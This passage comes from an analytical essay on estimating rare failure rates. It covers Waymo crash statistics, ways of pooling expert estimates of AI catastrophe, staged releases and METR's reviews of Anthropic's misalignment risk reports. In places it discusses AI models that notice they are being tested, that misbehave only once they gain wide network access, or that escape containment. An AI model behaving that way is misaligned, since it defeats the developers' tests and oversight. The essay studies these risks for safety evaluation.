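Driverless cars provide a longer record of rare failures from actual use, and a crash that sets off an airbag is much harder to overlook than a misleading sentence. But measuring their death rate requires a great deal of driving. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles as its baseline. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. Estimating the fleet's own death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

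At the time, such distances seemed out of reach for test fleets. Quartz (2026) reported that by March 2026 Waymo's driverless taxis had driven more than 220 million miles in five cities, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers. In Waymo's more recent figures, the rate of such crashes was 0.01 per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.21.

We can work out approximate crash counts from an earlier set of Waymo figures, which gives both the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided. The ranges in the last column reflect only random variation in Waymo's own count, because we treat the human benchmark as exact.

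| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 663 | 119 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment | 277 | 47 | 83% | 77–88% |
| Serious injury or death | 38 | 3 | 92% | 77–98% |

The evidence is strong for every row, but the range is widest for the most serious crashes. Their rate could be from about 2% to 23% of the human rate, a tenfold spread, whereas the injury rate is known to within about a fifth.

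The human benchmark and the definition of a crash are uncertain too. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American insurance research group IIHS, estimated that the cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. It counted only crashes that the police would probably have recorded, which were about 22% of automated vehicles' reported crashes by its estimate. Human drivers don't report every minor bump, so counting all of the automated vehicles' crashes would bias the comparison against those vehicles.

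Crash counts for a single city are small. In Atlanta, Waymo drove 5.4 million miles without a crash causing serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over the same distance. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have about a 30% chance of the same record. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.56 such crashes per million miles, about two and a half times the human rate. Waymo's record in other cities makes a rate that high implausible, but that conclusion depends on how well those cities represent Atlanta. Driving conditions vary a lot between cities, and Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

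Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, which covers 56.7 million miles to January 2025, examined injuries, airbag deployments and suspected serious injuries, partly because there was enough mileage to test them statistically. It found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval of 87% to 99%. A similar interval for fatal crashes would not have been informative. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 2.4 deaths in 220 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in no deaths over that distance, the upper limit would be about 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, still above the human rate. At the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in June 2026, reaching 8.8 billion miles would take about 40 years.

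Most of the statistical case that these cars prevent deaths therefore rests on the large fall in serious injuries, and on the assumption that deaths fall with them. This is reasonable for ordinary collisions, where the same mistakes cause both injuries and deaths. It would be wrong for a fault that almost never causes a minor crash but is usually fatal, such as a failure to recognise an unusual obstacle at high speed.

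## Expert estimates, risk reports and release decisions

Nobody has a count of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate, so for the most serious failures the distribution over rates comes almost entirely from expert judgement. Experts disagree widely. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Anyone who uses such judgements to decide on a release has to choose how to combine them, and that choice can change the combined estimate by a factor of ten.

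### Whether the mean is misleading

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest, argues that the average of uncertain risk estimates is misleading. It divides one kind of catastrophe, in which an out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity, into six steps that must all happen. These include safe systems proving much harder to build than unsafe ones, and nobody managing to contain the AI as its power grows. In a survey, 42 people interested in AI risk estimated the probability of each step. The essay then simulates 5,000 forecasts, each by multiplying together one randomly chosen answer per step.

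Just over half of these forecasts put the risk below 3%, while about 5% put it at 50% or more. A single low answer makes the whole product low, because the other probabilities can't exceed 100%. The essay's headline estimate is 1.6%, whereas multiplying the survey's average answers gives 18.7%.

The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, calculated by converting each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), averaging the logarithms of the odds, and converting the result back to a probability. Like a median, it gives little weight to a few very high forecasts. But if there is a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50%, that alone adds at least 2.5% to the overall probability, so 1.6% is too low on the essay's own figures. The ordinary average of the simulated forecasts is just under 10%.

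Critics made the same point with coins. Suppose a fair coin toss decides which of two weighted coins is tossed next, one that lands heads 1% of the time and another that lands heads 49% of the time. The chance of heads on the second toss is the arithmetic mean, 25%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. A bettor who wins $80 on heads and loses $20 on tails will gain $5 a game on average, but would refuse the bet if they used the 9% figure. The probability of a single event therefore has to be the arithmetic mean of its probabilities across the possible worlds, just as the chance that a model fails on its next use is the mean of its possible failure rates.

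Uncertainty about the steps doesn't lower this mean either. If the steps are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means. Multiplying the arithmetic mean answers for each step gives 9.7%, almost exactly the average of the simulated forecasts. The 18.7% came from taking the geometric mean of odds for each step before multiplying, and the 1.6% from taking it for the final products. So the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the choice of average, although the essay attributes it to overlooked uncertainty.

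If the steps are correlated, the mean does change. Suppose two steps each have a probability that is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The mean of their product is 25% if the probabilities vary independently and 41% if they are always both high or both low. The essay acknowledges that its method is "incredibly brittle" to correlations of this kind.

The dispute is partly about what the spread represents. If three experts put the chance of one event at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the geometric mean of their odds, which gives about 1%, is a reasonable way to pool their opinions. If the three figures instead describe equally likely states of the world, the probability is their average, 3.7%. The survey collected opinions, but the essay treats the simulated forecasts as possible states of the world. A respondent who answers 50% might think the risk really is 50%, or that it is equally likely to be 1% or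 99%, and the survey doesn't distinguish between these. The claim that we probably live in a low-risk world therefore needs more support than a wide spread of answers.

It also depends on the assumption that a catastrophe requires every step in a chain. Suppose there are three uncertain probabilities, each equally likely to be 1% or 50%. If they are the probabilities of three steps that must all happen, the overall risk is at most 0.25% in seven of the eight possible combinations. If they are the probabilities of three independent routes to catastrophe, any one of which is enough, the risk is below 3% in only one of the eight. The essay found only one published model with explicit probabilities to work from, a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which every step must happen.

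### When the spread matters to a decision

If every failure does the same harm and the harms add up, the expected harm is the exposure times the mean failure rate times the harm per failure. The spread of possible rates doesn't affect the expected harm. This changes if the harm per failure depends on how many failures there are.

Suppose a company's staff can handle 30 incidents a month at a cost of $1,000 each, and each incident beyond that causes $100,000 of damage. The company is choosing between two systems, each expected to cause ten incidents a month. System A's failure rate is known. System B has a 90% chance of causing no incidents and a 10% chance of causing about a hundred.

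| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected incidents | 10 | 10 |
| Expected cost if every incident costs $1,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Chance of more than 30 incidents | about 1 in 13 million | 10% |
| Expected cost with the limit of 30 | $10,000 | $703,000 |
| Chance of at least one incident | 99.995% | 10% |

With limited staff, System B costs seventy times as much as System A. But if a single incident would bankrupt the company, System B is much safer. Whether to prefer the less uncertain system therefore depends on how many failures would cause ruin.

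For very rare catastrophes, the mean failure rate is often enough to estimate the risk, even when one failure is ruinous. Suppose a system's rate of catastrophic failure per use is equally likely to be one in a trillion or one in ten billion, and the system is used 100 million times. A catastrophe is unlikely at either rate, so its overall probability is almost exactly the number of uses times the mean rate, or 0.5%. The spread between the possible rates starts to matter only when there are enough uses that the higher rate would probably produce a failure.

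Uncertainty about the failure rate also matters if someone can learn the true rate before deciding. Suppose a precaution would eliminate a risk and costs 5% as much as the catastrophe it prevents. If the risk is known to be 10%, the precaution is worth taking and further research has no value. If there is a 20% chance that the risk is 50% and an 80% chance that it is zero, the mean is still 10% and the precaution is again worth taking. But someone who first learned which case holds would take it only a fifth of the time, which would cut its average cost from 5% to 1% of the cost of the catastrophe.

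*'Dissolving' AI Risk* rightly recommends spending far more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and preparing a different strategy for each case. It is less clear about what to investigate. Its analysis singles out whether people could contain an AI that was gaining power. The 14 self-described experts put the chance that containment would fail at 76%, compared with 57% for the full group. The paper's conclusion instead names the difficulty of alignment as the best early sign of whether the risk is high or low.

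### Releasing in stages

A developer can learn about a system's failure rate by releasing it to a few users first. Suppose the developer believes there is a 90% chance that a model's rate of some serious failure is 1 in 100 million and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100,000. The mean is about 1 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the higher rate.

If the model then completes 300,000 uses without a failure, the chance of that result is 99.7% at the low rate and 5% at the high one. Bayes' rule gives

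(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.997) ≈ 0.6%

for the probability of the high rate. The mean rate falls about fifteenfold, to 1 in 15 million.

The table shows how much this helps if the developer plans 100 million uses in total and withdraws the model after any failure in the first stage. If the model gets through that stage without a failure, it stays in use even if it fails later.

| Length of first stage | Expected failures in total | Chance of withdrawing a low-rate model |
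|---|---|---|
| No first stage | 101 | 0 |
| 1,000 uses | 100 | 0.001% |
| 300,000 uses | 6 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 uses | 1 | 1% |

A stage helps only if it is long enough to expose the rate that the developer fears, and 1,000 uses is far too short.

What a failure implies about the model's failure rate also depends on when it happens. If the first failure comes just after 300,000 clean uses, there is an 85% chance that the model has the high rate, since a failure on any given use is a thousand times more likely at that rate. If it comes after a million clean uses, the chance is only 0.5%. Withdrawing the model after any failure, however late, would probably discard a good one, because even a model with the low rate has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 million uses.

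The safety researchers Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini studied this process for driverless cars and call it "bootstrapping" confidence. An operator starts with a short period of driving, in which an accident is unlikely even if the car is worse than hoped, and uses each period without an accident to justify a longer one. The researchers worked out how much confidence an operator can legitimately gain this way, and under what conditions. In the example above, a developer who accepted a 1% chance of failure in each stage could start with about 10,000 uses. Once the evidence had practically ruled out the high rate, each stage could be about a million uses.

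Small stages don't remove the original risk, however. Each stage may have only a 1% chance of a failure, but the chance of a failure in the first 300,000 uses is 9.8%, whether they make up one stage or thirty.

This is a serious limitation when the first failure is catastrophic. In all four rows of the table, the chance of at least one failure is 67%. The first stage prevents only the failures that would have followed the first. Early stages reduce the chance of a catastrophe only if they are also less dangerous, for example because a person approves each action or the model has no access to anything it could destroy. The developer then has to judge whether good behaviour under those restrictions will continue without them.

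Clean uses are weaker evidence if monitoring misses some failures. If it catches only half of them, 300,000 clean uses reduce the chance of the high rate to 2.4% instead of 0.6%. Early users may also differ from later ones. If the dangerous kind of request is one-tenth as common among early users, the chance of the high rate falls only to 7.6%. A model that misbehaves only when it has an unusual opportunity, such as access to a company's whole network, might have a clean record until the stage when it gets that access.

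### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published several assessments of how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from models acting autonomously against their developers' intentions was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, an outside research organisation, has reviewed several of them.

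In March 2026 METR (2026) agreed with a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, though it criticised parts of the reasoning and thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment tests. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. Those weeks are the same kind of evidence as a clean first stage, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely a dangerous model would have been to cause a visible incident in that time. If that chance was 20%, the quiet weeks reduce the odds that the model is dangerous by only a fifth.

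Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. They include claims that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent other kinds of misalignment from causing catastrophic harm. Anthropic had raised its overall rating for this risk from very low to low.

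In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

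Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

How long a low risk estimate remains valid depends on why it is low. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned and, if it is, a 1% chance that it could cause a catastrophe despite the safeguards. The overall risk is 0.1%. If a more capable successor raises the 1% to 50% and the chance of misalignment stays at 10%, the overall risk rises to 5%. An estimate that is low mainly because a model's capabilities are limited therefore needs revising with each more capable model. Anthropic lists a related limitation in its report, that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly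 with scale.

Reassuring results are weak evidence when they come from methods that might miss a high risk. The reviewers therefore agreed that the risk was low mostly because of their beliefs about the models' abilities, which in this case worked like a prior.

METR reached a similarly divided verdict on the risk that AI systems will automate research and development. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after much fuller access to non-public data, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because such a threshold is meant to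 trigger precautions before the risk becomes high, so a developer who looked only at the overall rating could miss the warning.

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in another METR investigation, thinks that checking companies' conclusions is the wrong priority for now. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra proposes that outside investigators instead produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that readers can form their own views and judge the investigators' work. The mathematics of clean tests supports this proposal, because a rating of "low" combines someone's prior with the evidence, and readers with a different prior can't update it without seeing the evidence separately.

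### Belief and plausibility instead of probability

Lohn instead proposes to stop asking experts for a single probability. In Lohn's view, uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, and one number can't show how much comes from each.

Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die. We have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so our *Belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides can have stars, since two are blank, so the *Plausibility* of rolling a star is 4/6. Belief measures the evidence for an outcome, Plausibility is one minus the evidence against it, and the difference between them measures our ignorance.

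The same information fits in a triplet, [evidence for, evidence against, ignorance], which for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn shows that a stated 25% chance of extinction could correspond to [0.25, 0.75, 0] or to [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. An expert with the first triplet claims to know a lot, including that extinction is fairly unlikely. An expert with the second has almost no evidence either way, and gets 25% only because the ratio of evidence for to evidence against is one to three.

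A hierarchical model can also separate ignorance from randomness. Suppose we start by considering every possible long-run share of starred sides equally likely. After we see one star in three sides, the chance that each hidden side has a star is 40%, and the chance of rolling a star is 37%, which lies between Belief and Plausibility. The model also gives a 29% chance that the die has only one star and an 11% chance that it has four. As with the bag of coins, the 37% is enough for a bet on a single roll, but a bet on the number of stars in a hundred rolls of the same die requires the whole distribution.

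Lohn could fairly answer that nothing we have seen justifies the starting assumption about the hidden sides. Belief and Plausibility don't require such an assumption. Neither do HIP-LLM's ranges of answers or the worst-case priors of conservative Bayesian inference, though these last two methods keep the ordinary rules of probability.

Combining experts' judgments is harder. In another of Lohn's examples, one witness is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard, while a second is 75% reliable and accuses Professor Plum. A common rule for combining such evidence discards the 60% chance that both are reliable, since they can't both be right, and rescales the rest. This gives a Belief of 50% in Mustard's guilt and 37.5% in Plum's, with 12.5% left as ignorance. With the first witness alone, ignorance was 20%, so the contradictory testimony lowered it, which is strange if the aim is to show how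 little we know. Experts who disagree strongly about AI catastrophe would create the same problem.

A wide range may also fail to settle a decision. If a developer will release a model only when the chance of catastrophe is below 1%, a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7% don't determine whether to release it. Either releasing the model or waiting then involves a judgement about whether to treat the probability as low enough. An explicit risk model at least makes that judgement visible and divides it into parts that other people can dispute, as critics did with the chain of six steps.

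The two approaches can work together, because Lohn's most practical proposal is to supplement the usual question to experts with two more, asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. If the answers are close to [0.25, 0.75, 0], further research would add little, and the choice is between accepting the risk, reducing it and abandoning the release. If they are close to [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], delaying the release to gather evidence could be worth far more, as long as some feasible test would give different results in a dangerous world and a safe one.
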